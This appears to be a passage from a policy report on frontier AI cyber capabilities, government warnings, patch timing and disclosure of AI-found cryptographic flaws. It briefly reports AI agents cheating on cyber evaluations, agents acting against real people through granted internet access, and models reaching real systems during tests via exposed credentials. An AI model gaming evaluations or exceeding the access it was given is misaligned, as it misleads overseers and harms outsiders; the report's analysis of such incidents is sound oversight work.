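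Anyone choosing defences needs to know where the model started, because a model that begins inside a network has not shown that it can get in. Readers also need to know whether anyone was defending the network, whether the test's designers had planted a route, how many attempts the model made and how much each was allowed to cost. A planted route guarantees that an attack is possible, which may not be true of the reader's own network.

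The notice should also disclose mistakes, such as the Zero Energy setup error, though others may be harder to spot. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Counting a shortcut as a break-in overstates the danger, so an institute should say whether it checked for cheating and removed the runs where it found any.

A test can also harm outsiders. AISI disclosed in August that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. The agents used internet access that AISI had given them to mimic an attacker's tools. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work around 1 October with tighter controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI publishes warnings about other people's models, so it could hardly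 have kept the incident quiet. The incident was also evidence of what agents do outside a simulation.

The main conditions fit in a short paragraph. For Zero Energy, it could read:

> GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in all 12 of our test runs, without human help. We had turned off the safeguards that limit what the public version will do. The network had stronger security than our earlier ones, but nobody was watching for intruders, and a mistake in our setup gave the model a head start. We do not know how it would do against a company with a security team.

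### Which advice follows from the results

The test did not show that every part of AISI's April advice works, though readers could easily assume it had. The table compares each April recommendation, and two from later in the year, with the published results.

| Recommendation | Finding that supports it | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Install updates regularly | The best US models wrote attacks for about half of 41 known browser flaws | How far a model gets when every machine is up to date |
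| Control who has access | Credential theft and movement between machines are part of the route through The Last Ones | How much a second login step would slow it |
| Configure systems securely | Mythos took over a weakly defended network | How much better settings help, since the Astra models beat a stronger network |
| Keep thorough logs | None | Whether a defender reading the logs would stop the attack |
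| Get Cyber Essentials | None | How a network that meets the scheme's rules would fare |
| Expose fewer systems to the internet | None in The Last Ones, where the attacker starts inside | How often a model gets in from outside |
| Discuss cyber risk at board level | None | No simulated network could test this |

Advice can be good even without a finding behind it. Logging has some evidence from an earlier round of AISI's tests. LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, anonymous notes on a government post from March, reports that AI attacks at that time set off noticeable alerts. A company with good monitoring could have caught them, though newer models may well be harder to detect. The case for Cyber Essentials comes from ordinary crime, since ministers say that certified firms suffer fewer damaging incidents. Some of that difference probably exists because careful firms are more likely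 to apply.

AISI could fill several of these gaps by attacking the same network repeatedly and changing one defence at a time. Suppose a model takes over the standard version in 60% of attempts, a fully updated version in 50%, and a version with a second login step in 10%. These numbers are invented, but with results like them a small firm would know to fix its logins first. Ten attempts per version would be too few to distinguish 60% from 50%. At $85 per attempt, a hundred attempts on each of the three versions would cost about $25,500 in computing, which is little for a government that wants millions of people to follow the advice.

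AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would test the advice on logging. The results might also show that some standard recommendations do very little against an AI attacker, which would be just as useful to publish.

### The warnings of 2026

The UK's NCSC and AISI published a joint post for security teams on 30 March, before the Mythos results. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* presented it as the counterpart to AISI's work on attacks. The post covered using AI to find weaknesses in a system, investigate suspicious activity, and respond automatically. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* explained that an automatic response might block traffic or revoke a user's access. According to LLM Wiki's notes, a wrong response could do more damage than the attack, and the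 post put accurate inventories among the first priorities.

The joint post gave security teams more to try than any of the later texts, but part of it was soon out of date. According to the same notes, no public model had finished the 32-step network when the post appeared. Little more than two weeks later, ministers wrote to business leaders about one that had.

In that letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis asked leaders to discuss cyber risk at their next board meeting, get Cyber Essentials certification, and sign up for Early Warning, a free NCSC service that alerts organisations to possible attacks. They also told small firms about a free toolkit and free insurance for those that obtain the certificate. A chief executive could follow all of this advice without understanding any technical terms.

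They were less careful with the evidence, writing that AISI assessed frontier models' capabilities as doubling every four months. AISI had measured only the length of task (in an expert's working time) that models complete 80% of the time, and in February it had estimated that this length doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length multiplies by about 5.9 in a year, compared with eight if it doubles every four months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat the earlier trend, so four months may prove closer to the truth. Readers still need to know what is doubling, because a model that handles tasks eight times as long does not make a company eight times as likely to suffer a break-in.

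The financial authorities went further in May. The Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said that current models' cyber capabilities already exceeded "what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at greater speed and lower cost. They were probably right about speed and cost, but the general claim went well beyond the public evidence. The best model in AISI's published tests that month had completed an attack on an undefended network in six out of ten attempts. The authorities' advice was broader than the ministers', and asked firms to be able to detect and contain attacks as well as prevent them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026).

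On 22 June, in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies told executives in all five countries, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They asked leaders to reduce what they expose to outsiders, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, limit access and rehearse for incidents. They gave no target for patching and did not say what would happen at the end of those months.

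Their timeline has held up fairly well. An open-weight model finished AISI's network in July. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to attack frameworks that anyone can get, together with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to other models.

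The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published the result. It wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It wanted IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Unlike the ministers in April and the Five Eyes leaders in June, the NCSC gave a timescale in its advice.

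### Is it enough to repeat the basics?

Officials have conceded part of an obvious criticism of these warnings, that the recommended measures are not new. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses to take "the same cyber hygiene measures" as they would against traditional threats. The Five Eyes leaders introduced their list by saying "These actions are not new". New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, told defenders in *Frontier AI* (2026) that effective security controls remain the best line of defence.

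A manager who hears that the danger is changing radically within months, and then reads the same advice as last year, may reasonably decide that someone is exaggerating. Companies that already follow the advice learn nothing from the warning, and it doesn't help the rest overcome whatever is probably stopping them, such as an old machine or a lack of staff.

Officials reply that AI attackers succeed because basic security is weak. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that the risk is rising "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can find and use long-tolerated weaknesses on a far greater scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said that none of the weaknesses exploited in the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing were new.

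Accidents provide similar evidence. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents are better evidence than tests on a simulated network, because nobody had arranged the weaknesses for the models to find.

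The NCSC is defending its own advice here, and its evidence is biased towards familiar-looking attacks, which defenders are more likely to detect. A new method could be missing from the count because nobody noticed it. There are also recorded exceptions. The agents that broke into MONAI Label used a flaw for which no patch existed, and Zero Energy's designers had planted no weakness. Basic measures such as dividing a network can limit the damage from such an attack, but regular updates would not have prevented the one on MONAI Label.

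The timing of the attacks supports the officials. In September, and again in early November, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but experts had seen no matching rise in attacks. The NCSC then reported a marked rise since September. Both accounts can be true if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster and had not yet done much with the many new ones. For now, then, the old advice addresses most current attacks.

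People may not follow this advice. In May 2025 the UK's NCSC said that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Attackers were trying to exploit the PHP flaws within five days of the fix. Yet Bitsight's scans found that organisations took 174 days to repair even half of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of flaws under attack, although nearly everyone responsible for a server had by then heard that updates matter.

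The officials' advice is sound, but the critics are right that repeating it will not get it done. A more urgent tone cannot close a gap between five days and 174 days. Narrowing it will take automatic updates, money, or a deadline with consequences.

There is less public evidence on the other basics. Kendall and Jarvis did not say how many businesses hold Cyber Essentials or how much safer those businesses are. The government does collect such information. In its May newsletter, the UK's technology department announced new results from the official survey of cyber security breaches (DSIT, 2026). A future letter could give the share of similar-sized firms that have each protection. Directors could then compare their company with others, and the government could check a year later whether the letter had worked.

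### Twelve days of exposure or one

A small calculation gives people a better reason to hurry than the word "urgent". Let *R* be the number of days an organisation takes to install a fix after its release, and *A* the number of days before attacks begin. The organisation is exposed for

*R* − *A* days, or zero if the fix comes first

Exploit code appeared two days after the Windows patch of January 2020. The two shortest deadlines in CISA's rules for known flaws are three days and 14 days. If attacks arrive after two days, an organisation that repairs in 14 days is exposed for 12 days, and one that repairs in three is exposed for one. Repairing a little under five times as fast therefore cuts exposure to a twelfth.

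| When attacks begin | Exposure with a 14-day repair | Exposure with a 3-day repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days after the fix | 4 days | None |
| 2 days after the fix | 12 days | 1 day |
| 5 days before the fix | 19 days | 8 days |

The first two rows show how AI affects an organisation that keeps patching at the same speed. If attackers cut their preparation from ten days to two, its exposure triples. The last row is a zero-day. Fast patching still helps, but it cannot remove the five days before the fix existed. During those days, the organisation depends on mitigations such as keeping the system off the internet.

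The difference grows with the number of flaws. Suppose 30 serious flaws a year affect a company, and they arrive at random. With 14-day repairs, at least one flaw is open to attack on about 63% of the days in the year. With three-day repairs, the figure is about 8%. A repair target that was tolerable when serious flaws were rare can therefore fail when AI is finding many more of them.

The model assumes that every attack is aimed at this company and that every flaw is equally useful to attackers, so the real risk is lower than the exposure. It also leaves out the risk of updating too quickly. An organisation that waits 14 days can learn from others whether an update breaks anything, and a hospital may have good reason to test a fix before using it in an operating theatre. During testing, the hospital can disconnect the machine or restrict access to it.

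### Advice that would suit AI attackers

The calculation suggests that the guidance should first add a numerical repair target. "In hours" is realistic for a laptop that updates itself or a cloud service with engineers on duty, but for an organisation that takes months to make repairs, it is no more useful than "immediately". An agency could ask for automatic updates wherever the maker offers them, repairs within three days for other internet-facing machines, and repairs within 14 days for the rest. It should then lower those numbers when new tests or attacks justify it, and explain which result prompted the change.

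Unsupported systems never receive fixes, so every new flaw in them stays open for as long as they remain in use. The Five Eyes leaders called them "strategic liabilities", and the NCSC has warned that some legacy technology may no longer be viable if nobody can secure it, as The Record reported. But a factory with a controller from 2009 cannot act on either statement. More useful advice would set a date by which owners must replace any machine without security updates or cut it off from other networks, starting with the machines that outsiders can reach.

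Organisations that write their own software can use AI to look for flaws before an attacker does. The UK's NCSC recommends starting with the systems that outsiders can reach and having both AI and people check the results. It also tells anyone using a model on someone else's servers to consider where they are and whose laws apply, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. The UK government has used models to find vulnerabilities in its own systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, the NCSC said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*.

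Advice should acknowledge that attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders, as Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September. An attacker whose AI agent fails on one server can move to the next, but a company's agent could break a system the company depends on, such as payroll. That is a good reason to let AI search for flaws now but keep a person in charge of repairs for longer. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that AI tools add to the need for trained people and secure development rather than replacing them. It expects many organisations, especially those without highly sensitive code, to use mostly AI companies' tools in the short term.

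More searching for vulnerabilities will produce more fixes. Computer Weekly reported that on 1 May Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across every type of software. Horne said that by November major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month.

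A deadline cannot help a team that receives more work than it can do. Suppose a hospital's staff can test and install 40 updates a week. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 200 after ten weeks. An update added to the end of the queue then waits five weeks, whatever the deadline, and later ones wait longer. The staff can put urgent fixes first, but that doesn't help much if most of the 60 are urgent.

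The remedy is to reduce the number of updates that need a person's attention. The NCSC recommended automatic updates, including for devices with built-in software, and "hot patching", which installs a fix without a restart, according to SQ Magazine's *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* (2026). It also wanted organisations to install updates by default, so that staff have to justify delaying an update rather than installing one. An agency could also suggest a rehearsal, which will teach a company more than another discussion of readiness. The company can pick a week, pretend that five of its main suppliers have issued critical fixes on the same day, and see how long the work takes.

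A firm with six employees and no IT department can do very little of this. It cannot review code or run a rehearsal, and it depends almost entirely on its suppliers. The most useful question its owner can ask them is "How many days after a fix comes out do you install it on our systems?" If the answer is "when you ask us to", the owner should change the contract or the supplier.

The UK has announced £90 million for cyber resilience and invited companies to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge, according to DSIT. Some of that money would protect more small firms if it went to hosting companies and IT contractors rather than to the firms directly, because one contractor can turn on automatic updates for hundreds of customers who never read the government's letter.

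## Issuing the warning and keeping it up to date

People who read a government warning rarely act on it immediately. They ask a colleague, look for a second source or wait to see what others do. Disaster researchers call this milling. An agency can't prevent milling, but it can try to make sure that whoever people consult has the same advice.

### Five things a warning needs

In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990), Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed more than 200 studies of warnings and how people respond to them. Before acting, a person has to hear the warning, understand it, believe it and decide that it applies to them. People are more likely to do this when the message gives the source, the hazard, the place, the time and the action to take. Mileti and Sorensen also found that officials worry too much about panic, which is rare, and that a false alarm does little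 damage to later warnings if somebody explains what went wrong.

In computing, the "place" is a product or a kind of system. There are also two times to give: when attacks may begin, and when the reader should finish the repair. A hospital manager who read NSA's press release of 2 December learned the source and the hazard. But the place was only "some cryptographic systems", the time was "immediately", and NSA had written the actions for people who run classified networks. An invented notice for everyone else shows how the agencies could have covered all five without naming an algorithm:

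> **CISA and NIST, Wednesday 2 December 2026, 2 p.m. Washington time.** AI companies have found weaknesses in some of the encryption that websites, apps and office networks use today. There is no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards do not have these weaknesses. These findings are separate from the research Anthropic published on Monday. **At home**, leave automatic updates on. If your phone no longer gets updates, plan to replace it. **At work**, ask each main supplier by 31 January when it will switch to post-quantum encryption. We will update this page at 2 p.m. on Friday, even if nothing has changed.

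### How frightening to be

*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, pooled the results of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations compared with a milder message or none. This means the typical person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was roughly twice as large when the message also assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work. Messages were also more effective when they recommended a one-time action rather than a repeated one.

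"Turn on automatic updates" probably suits a frightening message better than "stay vigilant". Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear backfired, which should reassure officials who water down every warning. But much of this research concerns people's choices about their own health, so it can't show whether a frightened board will pay for years of work on encryption, or whether frightened people will sell their savings. Constantin reported bitcoin at a two-year low the day after the December warning.

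### Putting a number on the danger

British intelligence analysts describe likelihood using a fixed scale, the probability yardstick, on which each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. American analysts have a similar scale with different boundaries.

| UK phrase | UK range | Nearest US phrase | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
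| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

An analyst in London would call a 42% chance of an attack a "realistic possibility", while one in Washington would call it "unlikely". Agencies drafting a joint Five Eyes notice would have to spot this difference and agree on a number.

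Readers who have never seen the scales do worse. In 1951 American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from the UN climate panel's reports, where "very likely" means a chance above 90%. Many readers thought the chance was well below 90%, even with the panel's definitions in front of them. Their estimates improved when the sentence itself included the number.

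An agency should therefore write the number next to the phrase, and say what would count as the event and by when. A bank can plan around "about a 45% chance that criminals can do this by the end of 2027", and people can check afterwards how well the agency judged such risks, whereas "not an immediate and widespread threat" is too vague for either purpose.

### The colour-coded terror alerts

From March 2002 to April 2011, the US government rated the terrorist threat on a five-colour scale, from green for low to red for severe. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. It rose to orange several times, and officials used red only once, for flights from Britain in August 2006.

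A change of colour gave the source and, vaguely, the hazard, but usually not the place, the time or the action to take. Most people had no way to behave differently on an orange day, and officials who tried to help sometimes made things worse. In February 2003, they suggested keeping plastic sheeting and duct tape at home, and shops around Washington sold out of both. A level that stays at yellow for years also stops giving people any information.

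Its replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, swapped the colours for alerts that were each to describe the threat and the steps to take, and to expire on a stated date. An AI threat level would be useful only if each change in level changed an instruction, for example by cutting the repair target for internet-facing machines from 14 days to three. Cyber agencies may be tempted to revive the old design anyway, because "AI threat level: high" is easy to publish after a worrying test result.

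### The order of briefing

The people who can fix a problem should hear about it first. In June 2026 Anthropic told the designers of HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, that it had found an attack on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reported that the attack significantly weakened HAWK but affected no system in use. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, the designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the public announcement. They could act that quickly because they'd had weeks to check the mathematics. HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review.

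Operators of critical systems should be warned next, because they need time to call in staff and plan for downtime. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2004 that some states and federal agencies first heard of changes under the colour system through media reports. A hospital that learns of a flaw from the news loses preparation time and must first check whether the story is true.

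A government should brief its allies before publishing the warning, because their citizens will ask them about it within hours. Martin reported that in December, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC could confirm the discovery to reporters the next day but had to refer some questions to NSA. Allies need both the facts and an agreed list of what they may confirm.

The public should hear last, after independent experts have had a few days to check the claim and the advice. The delay should be short, and everyone told earlier should publish the same instructions at the same time.

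A government may itself learn of a flaw only when the public does. Google researchers told Intel in June 2017 about Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws that affected most modern processors. Intel told some of its business partners but not US cyber officials, who learned of the flaws when the news broke in January 2018. The news came out six days before the agreed disclosure date, after outsiders noticed unexplained changes to Linux, whose code anyone can read.

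### Labels for sharing

Security teams mark what they share using the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains. The current version has these labels:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
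| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The difference between AMBER and AMBER+STRICT matters for small firms. An IT contractor that receives advice marked AMBER can pass it on to the dentists and garages it looks after. If the agency adds STRICT, the contractor can't share it, and those firms have to wait until the advice is published.

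Traffic Light Protocol labels depend on trust and have no legal force of their own. If a document mixes secrets with instructions, recipients have to treat all of it as secret. An agency should therefore put the finding in one document marked RED and the repair steps in another that it can relabel CLEAR on the day it issues the public warning.

### How embargoes fail

Suppose each person who knows an embargoed secret has a 0.5% chance of letting it slip in any given month, independently of the others. If *N* people know for *m* months, the chance of at least one leak is

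1 − 0.995^(*N* × *m*)

Suppose each person briefed has a 0.5% chance per month of leaking the information. If an agency briefs 200 people at the start of a three-month embargo, the chance of a leak is about 95%. If it briefs 20 at the start and the other 180 a week before the embargo ends, the chance falls to about 40%. The 0.5% figure is invented, and some people are more discreet than others, but the comparison supports briefing the biggest groups late.

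People can give away a secret without meaning to. According to Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Charles Hoskinson, one of the many cryptographers who knew of Anthropic's lattice results in advance, posted a hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Nobody can practically work backwards from a good hash to the text, so Hoskinson could post it without revealing the title and prove later that he had known it. But anyone can guess a title, hash it and check whether the hashes match. Michael DeBono found the title that way with the help of the AI models Gemini and Fable.

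If a title has ten places where the writer could have picked any of ten words, there are ten billion possible versions. A good graphics card can hash that many in seconds. Hoskinson could have prevented this guessing by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it and revealing both later, or by posting nothing.

An older case shows that experts briefed privately to settle a dispute can leak what they were told. In July 2008 software makers fixed a flaw that Dan Kaminsky had found in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. He wanted to withhold the details for about a month. Other researchers doubted that the flaw was new, so he briefed two of them privately, and they vouched for him in public. Thirteen days after the fix, another researcher guessed how the flaw worked. A company belonging to one of the two experts then posted a full explanation. It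 took the post down and apologised, but too late to contain the details.

Rumours can also begin with an honest guess. Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote in November that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". Zvi (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that much of the early alarm looks in hindsight like a misreading of Aaronson.

Aaronson couldn't see why Anthropic did not just release the lattice papers once the rumours started, given that they posed no imminent threat. Knodel (2026), discussing the same week in *How to Respond Not if but When*, instead wished everyone had waited patiently for the disclosure, and wrote that responsible communication sometimes means "waiting to communicate".

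Aaronson has the better argument about the lattice papers. An agency can't count on thousands of strangers to be patient, and each day of silence let people imagine something worse than the papers contained. Knodel's advice suits a finding whose details would help an attacker and whose repair has not started. Even then, the agency needs a short text ready for when the secret gets out, with the instructions it already intended to give. It can publish those instructions within the hour and still refuse to discuss the finding.

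### NSA or NIST?

Soghoian pointed out in December that NIST, which is responsible for the civilian encryption standards, did not link its one short statement from its home page or news pages. The most useful technical information came from NSA, which much of the field regards as a malicious actor. His account supports having NIST lead the public communication.

Mileti and Sorensen identified belief as one of the steps in responding to a warning, so distrust of the speaker makes a warning less effective. NSA was asking people to replace encryption they knew with encryption it recommended. Anyone who remembers Dual_EC_DRBG, the standard that NSA secretly influenced, has a reason to hesitate over that request. NIST is also used to writing for banks, hospitals and software firms.

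But the same affair also damaged NIST's reputation. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) describe how NIST and cryptographic researchers had moved from tension to trust before the "serious failure" of Dual_EC_DRBG. In Truthout's *Government standards agency strongly suggests dropping its own encryption standard*, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University said afterwards that NIST's decisions used to be opaque and were now "opaque and potentially malicious". The cr.yp.to blog (2014) accused NIST of ignoring serious objections to three standards and proposed that it record all its communication with NSA and publish it immediately.

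Immediate publication would have exposed the December findings. A weaker version might work. NIST would publish a log of its meetings with NSA immediately, so people would at least know when they took place, and publish the contents of the meetings after the repair.

NSA also knows things that NIST may not. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. If NIST issued a warning but hid that the facts came from NSA, and this came out later, it would look like a repeat of Dual_EC_DRBG.

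CISA and NIST should probably sign the public notice and say plainly in it that NSA assessed the finding. NIST can vouch for the list of standards that remain safe, and CISA can answer calls from organisations. NSA can then write a separate document for its own operators, as technical as it likes, because nobody else will have to interpret it.

### Letting outside cryptographers talk

According to Soghoian, the cryptographers who know the December findings have promised secrecy, and if they speak publicly they risk losing access to information about the biggest event of their careers. Most other academics have said little. The public has therefore had to rely on Matthew Prince, Rob Joyce and people interpreting clues, none of whom is both fully informed and independent.

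His complaint suggests briefing some cryptographers on terms that let them speak publicly. Without revealing the finding, they could say whether it is real, whether the recommended replacements avoid it, whether the advice matches the danger, and whether the secrecy still seems justified. The agency could ask them to remove a technical clue but could not change their verdict, because an endorsement is worth something only if the expert was free to refuse it in public.

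There are good reasons to limit how many people know before the warning is issued. VandeHei reported that the government and the AI companies had been talking since summer and that the secret had held for months. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it. NSA then issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, so a plan that needed weeks of outside review might have delayed it. The experts' names can also show outsiders where to look, for example if an agency calls in five specialists on elliptic curves.

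A handful of experts would be enough. At the invented leak rate above, briefing five people for one week adds less than one percentage point to the chance of a leak, a small risk for having someone credible to answer questions. The agency should choose them in a quiet year, from several specialities, and consult them regularly about routine matters too, so that a meeting would reveal nothing.

### The review of the lattice papers

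Anthropic arranged something close to this for its lattice papers. On 16 November it shared its results with several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group published a verdict on 30 November, the same day Anthropic released the papers.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained the result in terms a non-specialist could use. The new attack would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which were already far out of reach. Even 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. CIRG told organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption, choose the highest security level each application can support and design systems that can swap methods quickly. It expected researchers to improve the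 attack soon, but left open whether that would ever threaten the standards in practice.

Journalists had this information on the first day, and that evening Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, gave readers a calm account that cited reviewers who said current data was safe. Aaronson, writing hours earlier with only the title and what he had heard, also saw no imminent danger. But he wrote that some of the main post-quantum methods were "not really 'post-quantum' at all", which a hurried reader could take as a reason to stop migrating.

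On 1 December the security firm Trail of Bits published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), a set of questions and answers. It has separate answers for people who already used the affected standards and people who were planning to, and a separate question on RSA and elliptic curves. An official page could copy that layout, because most readers arrive with one question about their own system.

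The group's launch went less well. CIRG put up a website listing 21 cryptographers and a "forthcoming statement". Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, drew attention to it on X, then had to explain that CIRG was independent and that he had not meant to be mysterious. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted that the website did not say how the group chose incidents, how it would publish or whether it had any formal authority. Knodel found it ironic that people took a group set up to give measured advice as evidence of catastrophe. If the group had already existed for a year and published a few routine statements, the page would have attracted much less attention.

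CIRG's members also have ties to the standards they assessed. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, helped design both. People with the right expertise will often have such ties, and CIRG's recommendations do not look self-serving, since it urged NIST to standardise alternatives based on other designs. Readers could also check CIRG's verdict against Anthropic's papers. They could not check a secret finding this way, so published rules and a list of each member's interests would matter much more.

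CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. The same information would also help the December warning. Stating that AI had failed to break the post-quantum standards after a given amount of computing would give people a reason to trust them as replacements. The wording would need care, though, because readers could use a list of systems that resisted attack to infer which others had been broken.

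### One page that stays current

By 5 December the official account was scattered across the websites of NSA, CISA, NIST and the NCSC, and the companies had issued further statements. Shostack was collecting links to the most useful interpretations by outsiders, which an official page should have made unnecessary.

A page of record is one permanent address where the agency keeps its current advice. The top of the page gives the time of the last change and a sentence describing it, and older versions stay available. The page should also give the time of the next update, and the agency should post an update then even if it has nothing new to report, because people who know when to look again have less reason to trust rumours.

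Initial advice is often incomplete. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, a very widely used Java component, released version 2.15.0 to fix a critical flaw. The fix did not cover every case, so they released 2.16.0 a few days later, then 2.17.0 to fix another flaw, all within about eight days. An administrator who installed only the first version was soon out of date. A correction therefore has to address people who followed the earlier advice. It is much better to write "If you installed 2.15.0, install 2.17.0 as well" than to change the version number in the original guidance without saying so.

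Before an agency issues a warning, it should write a retraction and decide who may send it without further approval, so that it can correct a mistake quickly. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent an alert of an incoming missile to phones across the state. It took 38 minutes to send a correction the same way, partly because nobody had prepared one.

The agency should also commit to a date or condition for releasing the details, because otherwise nobody has to decide to end the secrecy and it tends to continue. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not say when they might publish what they had withheld. For the December findings, the agency could promise to name the affected methods once most critical systems have replaced them, or within a day if someone else publishes the attack. It could release the mathematics even later, since an adversary could use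 it on traffic recorded years earlier.

### Finding out whether people acted

Page views and headlines show that people noticed a warning, but not that they repaired anything. For encryption on public websites, the agency can track repairs by counting the certificates that use each type of key. Browser makers require certificate authorities to enter website certificates in public logs, and each entry shows the key type. An agency that wants to hide which type is weak should publish counts for all of them.

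Systems inside organisations are harder to see, and averages can mislead. Whitehouse's figure of 70% described UK traffic, whereas Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, cited a report that only 27% of companies were set to deploy the necessary protection in good time. The agency should count organisations as well as connections, and report hospitals and small firms separately.

It also has to allow for what would have happened anyway. Suppose that share of 27% had been rising by one percentage point a month, and a survey six months after the warning finds 40%. The old trend alone would have brought it to 33%, so the warning accounts for at most seven points. A random survey of 400 firms has a margin of error of about five points either way, so that figure is also uncertain. A larger survey, or a few questions added to one the government already runs, would be cheap compared with the migration.

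The agency should also ask why people did not act. If they never saw the warning, the agency needs other channels. If they saw it but thought it was meant for someone else, the wording failed. If they are waiting for a supplier, the next notice should go to the supplier.

The checklist below assumes the agency has already briefed those who can fix the problem and written its retraction. If attackers start using the weakness or the details leak, the agency should go back to the first row.

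| After publication | What to do |
|---|---|
| First hour | Check that the page loads and that the home page links to it. Confirm that allies, companies and phone staff are using the same text. Correct any error at once. |
| First day | Add answers to the questions callers ask most. Let the outside experts publish their verdict. Look for people confusing the warning with other news, and say what is separate. |
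| First week | Publish the promised update. Contact critical operators who have not replied. Read what outsiders have inferred and decide whether withholding the name still protects anyone. |
| First month | Publish the first count of repairs against the earlier trend. Find out what is holding the others back. Review the condition for releasing details, set the next review date and remove instructions that no longer apply. |
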